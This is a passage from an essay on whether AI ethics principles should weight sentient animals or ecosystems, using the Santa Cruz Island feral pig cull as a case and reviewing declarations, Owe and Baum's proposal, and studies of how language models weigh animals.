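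In 2005 and 2006, for example, hunters killed more than 5,000 feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, off California. The pigs, descended from farm animals that settlers had brought there in the nineteenth century, dug up rare native plants. Their piglets also attracted golden eagles, which ate the island's small foxes. These foxes live only on a few Californian islands, and fewer than a hundred were left on Santa Cruz.

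On a nature-based approach, the decision is fairly easy. The pigs were damaging the ecosystem and weren't native to it, so removing them helped it flourish.

A sentience-based adviser has to consider both the pigs and the foxes. Far more pigs were killed than there were foxes alive at the time, but saving the foxes also protected many later generations from the eagles. The adviser could support or oppose the killing, depending on how much the pigs suffered, whether contraception could have worked fast enough, and how many piglets would otherwise have been born only to die young.

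The two advisers would have disagreed more sharply if the pigs had threatened only the plants and not the foxes. The sentience-based adviser would have opposed the cull because no sentient being would have gained much from it, while the nature-based adviser would still have supported it.

The two approaches can also conflict over whether to preserve a species. The forum post *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to* discusses whether this ever matters more than animal welfare, using the example of screwworms, flies whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Someone who cares only about suffering has a strong reason to wipe screwworms out, while someone who thinks every species is valuable has at least some reason to keep them.

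The declarations do at least limit who may order a cull. Under the Montréal Declaration, only human beings may decide to kill, and this rule isn't restricted to killing people. UNESCO says that, as a rule, people shouldn't hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. So a model could advise the island's managers, but they would have to decide whether to cull the pigs.

### Putting both on one list

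The obvious solution is to include both sentient beings and nature. Owe and Baum suggest that AI principles should make AI's main objective to enhance "the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient life and the natural environment". They offer this as a stronger version of the Montréal principle. It requires developers to enhance well-being rather than merely permit it, and it adds the environment.

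It may also be narrower than the Montréal wording in one respect, because it covers sentient *life* rather than sentient *beings*. A conscious computer program would be a sentient being but perhaps not a living one.

The combined wording doesn't tell anyone what to do about the pigs. They are sentient life, and the island is part of the natural environment. Owe and Baum take no position on which nonhumans to consider or how to balance their interests against those of humans, because they only want to persuade the field to stop ignoring nonhumans. That is reasonable for a first paper, but somebody who builds a model has to go further. In earlier work that Moret cites, Baum had separated three choices that designers can't leave to the AI:

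- *standing*, or whose views or interests count
- *measurement*, or how to find out what those views or interests are
- *aggregation*, or how to combine them into one view that guides the AI

Combining the two lists settles only which entities have standing. Measuring their values is still difficult because, as Baum and Owe point out, techniques that infer values from human behaviour may not work for nonhumans. They mention proxies as one possibility, but a proxy for the river would first need to know what is good for it.

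Aggregation may be even harder. A designer could rank ecosystems above individual animals, which would permit almost any cull that helped native species, or rank animals first, which would leave the ecosystem with almost no influence. The designer could also weigh the two against each other. If each pig's life counts for 1, the cull is justified only if saving the plants and foxes is worth more than 5,000, but neither approach provides a common scale for measuring both.

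UNESCO expects its values to conflict and wants people to assess each case in context, respect proportionality and human rights, and consult a broad range of stakeholders. This guidance helps when a company's plans threaten people's rights, but much less when pigs threaten plants, because human rights don't favour either pigs or plants.

### What models do when nobody has chosen the weights

A document can leave these weights unspecified, but a model will usually assign some when a planner asks it for advice, based on whatever it learned in training.

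In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 short statements in which a speaker treats an animal as something to eat, wear, hunt or otherwise use, for example by praising a pigskin jacket. The researchers asked whether each statement was *speciesist*, meaning that it discriminated by species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. They called the use of animals for fur wrong much more often (49%) than the use of animals for meat (28%), a pattern similar to Western public opinion.

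A low score on the second question doesn't show that a model ignores animals, since many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with a leather jacket. The second part of the study is more useful here because it made seven models choose which of two sinking boats to save, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs. The models chose one human over several animals more often than human participants had. But when a case described a human and an animal as having equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference between species. The researchers cautiously suggest that models may be weighing mental capacity rather than species. If so, the models would give little weight to the trout and none to the willow or the river.

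These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may answer differently. In the study, though, newer or more capable models weren't consistently more likely to condemn the statements.

Developers can change such tendencies, at least for a while. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wrote a test of 26 questions about animal welfare in settings such as farming, city planning and wildlife management. Another model marks each answer on up to 13 points, and a refusal to discuss the problem scores badly. They trained a small model on about 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on the test. A version trained on questions with compassionate answers scored 40%, but it had far less text to learn from, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

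The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals. So a developer could train a model to treat animals as stakeholders, then undo this at the next stage of training without anyone deciding to.

Both studies measure regard for animals, and a model could do well on either while giving ecosystems no weight. To test for that, researchers would have to keep the effects on people and animals the same and change only what happens to the ecosystem. For example, they could ask a model about culling 500 rats on each of two remote islands that nobody will ever visit. On one island the rats are destroying the last patches of a rare moss, and on the other they threaten nothing. A model that gave weight only to sentient beings would give the same advice about both culls.
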